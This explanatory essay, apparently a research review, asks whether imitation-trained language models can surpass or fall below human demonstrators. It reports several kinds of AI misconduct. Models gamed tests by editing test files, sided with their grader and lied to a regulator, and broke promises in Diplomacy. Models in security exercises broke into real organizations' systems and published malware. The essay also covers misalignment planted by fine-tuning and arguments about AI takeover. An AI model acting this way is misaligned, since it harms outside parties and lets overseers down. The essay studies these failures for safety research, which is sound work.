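Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether such biases in language models come from pretraining or from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each model's own instruction data and on the other's, with three runs per combination. They measured 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias.

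Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, on a scale where 0 means no separation between groups and 1 means perfect separation. Both values are low, so much of the variation has other causes. Two other pretrained models showed the same pattern. But the first pair, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture, so human text may not explain the whole difference. Fine-tuning still had large effects on individual biases. On one test of whether a believable conclusion sways the model's judgment of an argument, it moved T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

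Without human scores on the same questions, these results can't show whether the models are more biased than people. Papers that compare models with humans reach different conclusions, sometimes about the same study. *CogBias* (2026) cites a study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi as evidence that GPT-4 makes two errors about as often as humans do: neglecting base rates and judging a combination of events more likely than one of them alone. Koopman and Zuccon list the same study among those in which models behave differently from humans. They also cite an experiment in which early models made human-like reasoning errors that later ones largely avoided.

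By contrast, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify human biases, and do so more with each generation. They study social bias, which is often covert, so both trends could be real. Developers can easily score a model on a logic puzzle with a known answer, but they may not notice a prejudice that appears only indirectly.

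Language models may also exaggerate human moral preferences. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, asked four models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Like humans, they generally preferred saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences were often more extreme. A low temperature or later training could cause this. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" can change the models' answers, which casts doubt on such comparisons.

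Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) warn in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a model with fewer human biases may still decide badly. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) therefore sorts answers into rational, human-like and other. The third group contains mistakes that people don't typically make, which a test for human biases alone would miss.

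### Which flaws curation can remove

Developers can try to prevent these flaws by choosing better demonstrators, or by filtering out or correcting bad demonstrations. Filtering works best when there is a reliable check. For example, a developer can run code against tests and drop what fails, or ask the model a factual question before fine-tuning to see whether it knows the answer. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning on facts the model probably knows gives better accuracy than fine-tuning on everything.

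*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that the most accurate teacher isn't always the best choice for a simplified student that filters out some of its teachers' errors. A teacher who makes scattered slips may be better than one who makes fewer errors but always the same ones.

Adding good demonstrations works less well than removing bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python program, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code. Code-related prompts could also trigger misalignment in models trained on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code.

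In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip. A developer who tested only the road trip question would conclude that the good recipes had prevented misalignment. They also tried relabeling the bad behavior as acceptable in the training prompts. This lowered misalignment on standard tests, but prompts that resembled the new wording could then trigger it.

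Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that curating only the fine-tuning data will leave many biases in place, because those biases come from pretraining. Curating the pretraining text also has limits. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one pretrained on filtered text and one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI. These two were the least misaligned at first, but after fine-tuning on bad demonstrations, all four became misaligned and none was consistently more resistant. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data of small models trained on artificial tasks. The share had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but it mattered more for a hard one. The lowest share tested was 32.5%, so the experiment does not show what removing all such examples would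 do.

Curators can't reliably remove flaws that they share with the demonstrators, and they can make an error more common if most people make it. Suppose both groups come from the same population, and a curator keeps a demonstration only if they would have given the same answer. If 20% of people believe a myth, one round of curation reduces its share of the demonstrations from 20% to 5.9%, and a second round reduces it to 1.5%. If 60% believe it, its share rises to 69% and then to 77%.

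Hiring educated curators may not be enough. Koopman and Zuccon cite a study of 829 people in which education made little difference to belief in the psychology myths. Outside sources can help, depending on their quality. When Koopman and Zuccon gave the models a web passage about each myth, one model's acceptance of the myths fell from 8% to zero, while another's rose from 8% to 10%.

Some judgments, such as which of two answers is more helpful or which risk is acceptable, can't be checked against an outside source. A strong model might know better than its curators in these cases, but Burns and colleagues got their weakest results on one such task, predicting which answers people prefer.

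## Experiments that train language models against a discriminator

A fine-tuned language model learns from text that people wrote but then has to continue its own text, so its errors can compound. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Braverman and colleagues showing that language models become less certain about the next token the longer they write. A perfect imitator's uncertainty would stay stable, because its text would be just like the text it learned from.

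Alternatively, the model can write complete answers, which are then compared with human ones. Training then covers the situations the model itself creates, and the score applies to the whole answer. The model can also reason before it answers, even if the demonstrations contain only answers. The score can come from a discriminator, as in adversarial imitation, but the guarantees then cover only the differences the discriminator can detect.

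### Matching the features of whole completions

Jelassi and colleagues' method, energy-based fine-tuning, uses a fixed comparison in place of a trained discriminator:

1. The model reads the beginning of a text from the training data and writes several continuations of 8 tokens each.
2. A frozen copy of the original model processes these continuations and the real one. Its internal activations at three depths serve as a list of features, f.
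3. Each continuation y gets the reward 2f(y)·f(h) − 2 × the average of f(y)·f(y′), where h is the real continuation and y′ stands for the model's other continuations.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the continuations with high rewards more probable.

The first term rewards similarity to the real text and the second penalizes repetition. Suppose humans continue a prompt with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time, and that f(A) and f(B) are orthogonal vectors of length 1. The average reward for A is then twice the difference between 70% and the rate at which the model writes A. If the model writes A 90% of the time, the average reward is −0.4 for A and +0.4 for B, so the model shifts toward B until its rates match the human ones. Like moment matching, this reward penalizes doing something too often as much as doing it too rarely.

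The researchers compared energy-based fine-tuning with ordinary fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning from a verifier, a program that checks answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. When the model chose the most likely token at each step, it solved 54.8% of test problems after energy-based fine-tuning, 48.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.5% after reinforcement learning with unit tests. When trained on raw code from GitHub, which has no tests, it reached 54.8% with energy-based fine-tuning and 50.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. In translation, with a 1-billion-parameter model, the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was small (0.725 against 0.717 on a standard quality score).

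A lower loss on held-out reference solutions means that a model is closer to its demonstrators, because differences in this loss are differences in forward KL. The loss was 0.338 before training, 0.289 after fine-tuning and 0.207 after energy-based fine-tuning, but 0.774 after reinforcement learning. Energy-based fine-tuning therefore moved the model toward the demonstrators and reinforcement learning moved it away, although the two methods produced similar accuracy.

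A feature network with random weights did only modestly worse, and a larger one did no better. Much of the gain may therefore come from training on the model's own outputs rather than from a deep comparison of meaning.

### A critic that compares two answers

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a discriminator that reasons before it decides. They call it a critic and their method RARO. A single language model plays both roles:

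1. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees this answer beside the expert's, reasons about both, and picks one or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning improves both roles at once.

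The tie option matters once the policy gets good. Without it, the critic would have to guess between equally good answers, and the policy's reward would be mostly noise. Because a tie is worth 0.55, the critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring one whenever its best guess has less than a 55% chance of being right.

The table compares RARO with fine-tuning, with the best of several baselines that use no verifier, and with reinforcement learning from a verifier.

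| Task | Model size | Fine-tuning | Best baseline without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (accuracy) | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (accuracy) | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (wins against human poems) | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers dropped every puzzle it couldn't solve, so it was right on all the remaining ones. The model trained to imitate it scored about 46 points lower. With twice as many tokens for reasoning at test time, the trained model's accuracy rose to 61.3%. It tried combinations, identified those that failed and tried others, although no demonstration contained such a search.

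DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and its demonstrations contained only the final answers. For poetry, the experts were human poets, and GPT-5 judged which poem was better. A model that imitated the poets exactly would win about half the time, so a 25% win rate is a large improvement but still leaves the model well below the poets.

The critic is prompted to pick the correct answer or the better poem, not the one the expert wrote, so it starts with the language model's existing ability to judge quality. But it is rewarded only for identifying the expert's work. If the policy began to write better poems than the humans, a critic that could detect the difference could get more reward by learning to reject the better poem. The game therefore still has a ceiling in principle, though these models were too weak to test it.

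Adversarial training is also unstable. Cai and colleagues had to keep old answers in the critic's training data, because otherwise the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Without the old answers, the critic eventually labeled everything a tie, and accuracy on DeepMath with a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. A critic that didn't reason also ended up labeling everything a tie. In poetry, the rewards oscillated even with all the safeguards.

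### A model as its own discriminator

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, also uses one model for both roles, but without a separate judging step. The model first answers each prompt in the training data. Training then makes the demonstrator's answer more probable and the model's own answer less probable, relative to the previous version of the model. The process repeats with the new version.

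*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a form of adversarial imitation. The discriminator's score for an answer is β ln(new probability / old probability), where β is a constant, so training needs no separate discriminator network. This score has no upper limit, which can make training unstable. The paper's variant instead trains the score toward one fixed value for demonstrations and another for the model's own answers. After three rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the average over four standard tests was 66.7% for the variant, 64.8% for SPIN and 64.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 14 billion parameters, the variant's lead over fine-tuning was only 0.7 points.

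This analysis also explains why self-play of this kind has a ceiling. Training treats the model's own answer as the bad example even when it is as good as the demonstrator's or better, and Li and colleagues identify such cases as a source of misleading training signals. Their convergence proof assumes that some available model reproduces the demonstrator, and it applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers use the model from the last round.

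### Correct answers that look human

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines a discriminator with a verifier. Its method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's score for an answer (1 or 0) by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration, and uses the product as the reward. A wrong answer gets no reward, however human it looks. The discriminator is a separate copy of the model and trains only on answers that pass the verifier, so it learns how the model's correct answers differ from the demonstrations.

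With an ideal discriminator, the average reward is at most half the share of answers that pass, and it reaches this limit only if the passing answers match the demonstrations in every feature available to the discriminator. VARL therefore discourages departures from the demonstrations' style, whether better or worse, but sets no ceiling on how often the model is right.

The first test was fixing bugs in 22,000 programs from coding competitions, with human fixes as demonstrations. VARL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as the humans'. With reinforcement learning from the verifier alone, the model was about as accurate, but it learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against its instructions.

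For stories, the verifier was another language model that compared each story with a human one. A different model, GPT-5.5, judged the final comparisons, and the share that the trained model won rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

The third test used a verifier that the model could cheat. In Countdown-Code, the model must solve an arithmetic puzzle and return the solution with an unchanged test file, but it can pass by editing the test. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this cheat. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as training on the true score, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on the flawed verifier led to cheating more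 than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. But the strongest penalty tested had a coefficient of 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, this allows the best policy to make a response up to e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so the comparison shows little about stricter penalties.

Multiplying the two scores was important. When the researchers added them instead, a cheating answer still earned the verifier's full point after the discriminator had learned to recognize it.

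Exact matching would not have produced such a low rate of cheating, because a model that matched the demonstrations would cheat 10% of the time. Suppose 1% of the model's passing answers are cheats. An ideal discriminator would then give a cheat a D of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01) = 0.91 and an honest answer a D of 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99) = 0.48. A cheat would get almost twice the reward of an honest answer, so cheating should become more common again.

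In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to treat it as a sign that the model had produced an output. The discriminator also kept training on a sample of old outputs, which may have prolonged the effect. If so, the model was safer than its demonstrators because the discriminator was imperfect, and longer training might bring some of the cheating back.

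### What demonstrations teach without a verifier

Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score alone. In bug fixing, this taught the model to make small edits but did not improve its accuracy. They point out that a discriminator that could recognize correct fixes would have worked as a verifier. Correctness has to be worked out, unlike the size of an edit, which is visible in every demonstration. In Countdown-Code, this training led to little cheating but no meaningful gain in accuracy.

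RARO's results show that demonstrations can teach correctness if the discriminator is good enough. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* by changing only the size of the discriminator, which they call a judge. The judge sees one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. That probability is the model's only reward, apart from a format check. On four-digit multiplication, judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were enough to match training with a verifier. On a version of Countdown-Code, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge led to higher accuracy than training with a verifier, although it took 4,000 steps, more than the baselines received.

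A large discriminator may already be able to do arithmetic. The demonstrations then only need to show that the reference answers differ in being correct, much as a weak teacher's labels can show a strong student which task to perform. Short answers also help, because a number leaves little room for differences in style. A bug fix or an essay has many superficial features that a discriminator can use instead of correctness. Bou and colleagues expect these features to become less useful as the model learns to match them, which would push the discriminator toward deeper differences, but they add that the discriminator's capacity limits how far this can go.

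### Differences that a discriminator can miss

The tests of energy-based fine-tuning, RARO and VARL used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might fool a discriminator in ways these models could not.

Automated judges are a weak check on open-ended writing. GPT-5.5 gave its highest win rate to the method that made most stories ominous, because a judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect that a method's stories are all alike. The critic in RARO is also a language model, so it may favor the same kinds of poems as GPT-5. Bou and colleagues used human experts in one test, to judge grant proposal abstracts that their model wrote from the title alone. The experts found these harder to distinguish from real abstracts than those written by leading language models. But this test rewards abstracts for sounding real, even if the projects they describe wouldn't work.

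People also have to decide what the discriminator sees. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. They got better results by giving it summaries of plot, characters, coherence, style and originality, although differences that the summaries leave out cannot affect its score.

VARL and the method of Bou and colleagues hide the model's private reasoning from the discriminator, and RARO hides it from the critic. The demonstrations also contain no reasoning, so they set neither a floor nor a ceiling for the model's reasoning.

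Developers sometimes weaken the discriminator on purpose. VARL stops updating it while its accuracy on the latest outputs is above 80%, because a discriminator that is almost always right gives the model little to learn from. If the discriminator reaches 80% by recognizing an obvious pattern in the model's outputs, it may not learn to detect a rare harm until the model stops producing that pattern.

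The Countdown-Code test, with 800 problems, was probably too small to reveal a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

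## Observations of systems trained beyond their demonstrations

Many AI systems first learn to imitate demonstrations, and their developers then train them further on a reward. Games give the clearest record of the results, because ratings put people and programs on the same scale.

### Go with and without human games

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the training of DeepMind's program AlphaGo. A network first learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs, until it predicted 57% of their moves. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose winning moves. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of games.

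The full program also searched ahead through promising moves and the replies to them, using another network to estimate who was winning. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, the imitation network alone rated about 1,500 and the full program on one machine about 2,900. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), AlphaGo beat the professional Fan Hui 5–0 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. It still used the original imitation network to suggest moves for the search. Silver and colleagues found that this worked better than using the stronger copy, presumably because humans consider a more varied set of good moves.

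AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, used no human games. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero outperformed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training. It rediscovered standard corner openings that human players learn and also found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this imitator improved faster at first, but the self-taught network overtook it after about 20 hours. The imitator leveled off at a rating of about 3,500, while the self-taught network passed 4,000. A 500-point lead means winning about 95% of games. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves throughout training, even after it became the stronger player.

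Both players in this comparison used search, so the 3,500 rating does not reflect imitation alone. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that after 40 days of training, the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800, so training on a reward took the network past the best humans only when combined with search.

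### StarCraft and Diplomacy

AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, played the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an imitator trained on 971,000 games by players rated above 3,500, then refined on wins by players rated above 6,200. The imitator reached a rating of 3,699, which placed it above 84% of ranked human players but near the bottom of the range of players it had copied.

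Reinforcement learning against a league of other agents raised the rating to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races the agent played. A KL penalty kept the agents close to the imitator during this training. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked players and had overtaken most of their demonstrators, although their ratings don't show that they were better than the best ones.

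In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and depend on alliances. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes an agent trained without human data for the version of the game in which players cannot send messages. The agent's strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. In a two-player contest such as Go, an optimal strategy is safe against any opponent, but in Diplomacy a good move depends on what potential allies expect.

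*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that searches for the policy with the highest expected score, minus a KL penalty for departing from a model trained to imitate human players. In Diplomacy, the agent predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model did and played much better. Bakhtin and colleagues later combined this method with reinforcement learning and entered two agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Both agents had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games.

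Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, played Diplomacy and negotiated with other players in writing. Over 40 games in an online league, its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its planning included a penalty for departing from human play. The penalty helped its performance because the other players were human, but it did less to keep it honest. In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues describe games in which Cicero made promises to allies and broke them, as human players also do, although Meta had tried to make it largely honest.

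### Proofs that no mathematician had found

Developers train language models in a similar way, first to imitate human text and then with reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2026, such models settled long-open problems in mathematics. One was the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

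Results like this show that imitation followed by reinforcement learning can go beyond what any human has done. They leave open whether matching alone could, because the models had also learned from rewards. An exact imitator could achieve something new by making many more attempts than people have, even if it were no better than a person on any single attempt. Suppose that a good mathematician has a one-in-a-million chance of solving some problem on each attempt, and that people have made 10,000 attempts. The chance that someone has solved it is about 1%. An exact imitator that makes 3 million independent attempts would have a 95% chance of finding a solution, and a proof checker could pick it out.

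An unprecedented proof is good evidence that human knowledge does not limit the system as a whole. But we can infer little from it about the limit of a single attempt unless we know how many attempts the system made and how it chose among them.

### Which stage supplies the ability

Imitation probably supplies most of the information in a language model. When the model trains on human text, every token provides information about what should come next. Reinforcement learning that only marks a whole answer right or wrong provides at most one bit per answer, however long the answer is. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits.

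A comparison of probabilities supports the same conclusion. Suppose the only correct answer to a question is a particular sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model that picks tokens at random has about one chance in 2³¹² of producing it. Suppose imitation raises the chance to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation has contributed about 302 doublings of the probability and reinforcement learning about 10, but those last 10 turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds.

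The balance shifts if a task has many steps. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and the imitator gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the chance becomes 36%. The chance of success has doubled about 65 times, even though the imitator could already get each step right some of the time.

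Experiments on earlier reasoning models leave open how often reinforcement learning adds something new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained this way did better on the first try, but that the models they started from could solve at least as many problems when given enough tries. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for longer and found tasks on which the original model failed in every attempt. But a finite number of failures doesn't rule out that the original model would solve such a task once in a million tries.

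The reasoning that models write before they answer is also still mostly readable. Reinforcement learning on final answers does not directly reward readable reasoning, so its readability suggests that the models retain much of what they learned from human text. Readability is weaker evidence about how they decide what to write, since a person with an entirely new idea also explains it in familiar words.

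For safety, the share of information that each stage of training supplies matters less than what that information changes. A model's knowledge of geography takes up far more of its training than its willingness to cheat. If 10 doublings in probability are enough to make a rare solution routine, they can do the same for a harmful act that the imitator commits once in 1,000 tries. A model that gets nearly all of its ability from imitation may therefore still fall below the human level of safety.

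### Siding with the grader

A model trained on rewards may learn to do what people intended, or it may learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader:

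1. They wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that described the grader as rewarding one coding style and the user or developer as preferring another.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They measured how often each copy used the first style. The difference between the two rates is the "grader gap".

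If the first copy uses the style in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. Comparing two copies cancels out any general preference for one style.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap tended to be larger in later versions. It stayed small when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, so the change was specific to the grader and not a general rise in obedience.

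Coding style is harmless, but the same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Whether the model believed the grader rewarded honesty affected the late version's honesty much more than the early version's. Such a model could pass a safety test because it expects honesty to be rewarded, and behave differently when it doesn't expect that.

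The measure also gave the expected results on models with a known training history. After researchers trained an open model to hack rewards, its average gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86. The gap changed much less in a second reward-hacking model, which fits its trainers' view that it had learned the behavior less deeply.

People also adapt to whoever judges their work, so a model can have a gap above zero without departing from human behavior. A human baseline would require people with matched beliefs about who rewards what. The o3 experiment instead shows a trend within one training run. This is good evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning can move a model toward what its grader rewards, but it doesn't show how much the latest version differs from people.

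### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All three happened during a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and find hidden text. A fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The instructions did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open.

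Anthropic describes the incidents as follows:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for the programming language Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one.
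- An internal research model lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated system nearby. It stopped after recognizing a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The first explanation was that the models had believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic now considers their reasoning biased and their conduct reckless. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of evidence from the PyPI incident, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said the systems were real for only 1% of its actions. In reruns, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change what the model did. Telling it unambiguously that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from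 uploading the package by its original route.

The model's own recent actions also influenced it. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. This resembles the "latching" of imitators that treat their own past choices as evidence, although persistence learned from rewards could have the same effect.

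The incidents in the July report involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Most runs probably never offered an opportunity to do harm, so this low rate does not measure the models' willingness to do it. Anthropic therefore built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Those rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. The models also suspected, correctly, that the exercise was a simulation.

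The configuration error can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorized actions.

### Whether human professionals would have done the same

A human security tester might make some of these mistakes, such as attacking the wrong company if it shared its name with the fictional target and nobody had specified the limits. It is harder to imagine one looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, registering a disposable email address and publishing malware in a public repository, all for an exercise. Professionals usually work within an agreed scope, and they risk prosecution and their careers if they exceed it. An accurate imitator would copy the restraint that these risks produce,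 even though it does not face them.

This is only an informed guess. Anthropic's simulated exercises compare models with one another and don't measure how often people would act the same way.

The closest comparison with people involves much less serious misconduct. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which a participant reports ten private die rolls and earns one cent per point. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls, and 975 others received such instructions and could earn more by following them. The researchers gave the same kinds of instructions to language models.

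People and models nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while people were much more likely to refuse and report honestly. Across the models, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions worked best as a remedy, and general reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective.

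An exact imitator of these human agents would have refused more often than the models did, so the models fell below a human safety floor on this task. Training them to follow instructions may be the reason, though the study did not compare the models before and after that training. The study has limited relevance to the break-ins because its models are older, the stakes were a few cents, and obeying a dishonest order is different from exceeding one's authority without being asked.

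A modest study could answer the question about security professionals more directly by giving them the same simulated exercise, with a realistic but harmless internet. If none of 30 participants took a severely harmful action, the human rate would be below about 10% with 95% confidence. That would be far below Mythos 5's 82% and also below its successors' rates. Such a study could not set a floor for rare harms, because showing that the human rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants without a single case.

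### Effects of training that outcomes alone cannot separate

Even with a human baseline, the incidents would not show which stage of training went wrong. A commercial model learns from human text, selected demonstrations, human or automated ratings and many kinds of reward, and developers change several of these between versions. Few firms publish comparisons of the same model at different stages of training.

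Anthropic's published comparisons suggest that the content of reinforcement learning matters more than the amount. Its researchers scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 to 10, where lower is better. During the reinforcement learning of Opus 5, the average fell from about 4.4 early on to about 1.7. Versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first part of their training averaged about 5.2 at the point where their training diverged. The final Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, while a version that practiced more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits averaged 2.8. Some of those tasks rewarded the model only for accepting that it could not finish.

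Training on flawed tasks can have the opposite effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation, this variant attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. The o3 training run that made the model side with the grader more often included no safety training, so its result does not conflict with the improvement in Opus 5.

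These comparisons are between early and late reinforcement learning, or between one kind of reward and another. None starts from a system trained only by imitation, so they can't show whether the starting point was as safe as the human demonstrators.

An imitator would also be hard to add to the comparison, because a weak model may do little harm only for lack of skill. Suppose an imitator is able to break into a real system in 1% of runs and does so in half of those, or 0.5% of all runs. Suppose that after reinforcement learning, the model is able to break in in 80% of runs and does so in a quarter of those, or 20% of all runs. The trained model is half as likely to break in when it can, but it breaks in 40 times as often overall. Anthropic kept the exploits in its Hugging Face simulation simple so that the test would measure willingness more than skill.

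## Arguments about whether a very capable imitator would be safe

Nobody can safely test whether an AI system would cause human extinction, so claims about this risk rest on argument. Cohen and Hutter argue that training pushes a capable imitator toward behavior that nobody can distinguish from a human's, and that an imitator that took control of humanity and let it die out would be imitating badly.

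In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a very capable imitator would cause human extinction. They conclude that anyone who predicts this should have to justify every step of the prediction. Their claim covers only systems trained purely to imitate, and it doesn't address lesser harms. They regard agents trained to plan over the long term as a real danger and want regulators to treat the two kinds of system differently. Most current chatbots also learn from rewards, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

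A takeover would be an obvious failure of imitation once it happened, but training measures imitation on average. If an imitator attempted a takeover in one conversation in a billion and otherwise matched humans exactly, its forward KL would be only a billionth of a nat per conversation. Most of the objections describe how a system could do well in training and still fail in such rare cases.

### A planner copied almost correctly

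In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that imitating people may be unsafe because people plan. A flexible model trained on human decisions should learn roughly the process that produced them, including the planning, but it will probably get some details wrong. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. It might then gather money or computing power, because these help with almost any long-term goal. Krueger is unsure how much this matters. He notes that small errors in the learned process may be harmless, and that developers could choose a class of models that excludes planners.

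Cohen and Hutter read the objection as a claim that "achieve this goal in the best way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would". They reply that if the best way to reach a goal involves taking control of humanity to be sure of success, no human has ever acted optimally, so an optimal planner would predict human behavior badly. They also argue that a model that acted like a human in most situations and optimally in a few would be more complicated than one that always acted like a human. They expect training to correct a model if a small change would improve its fit.

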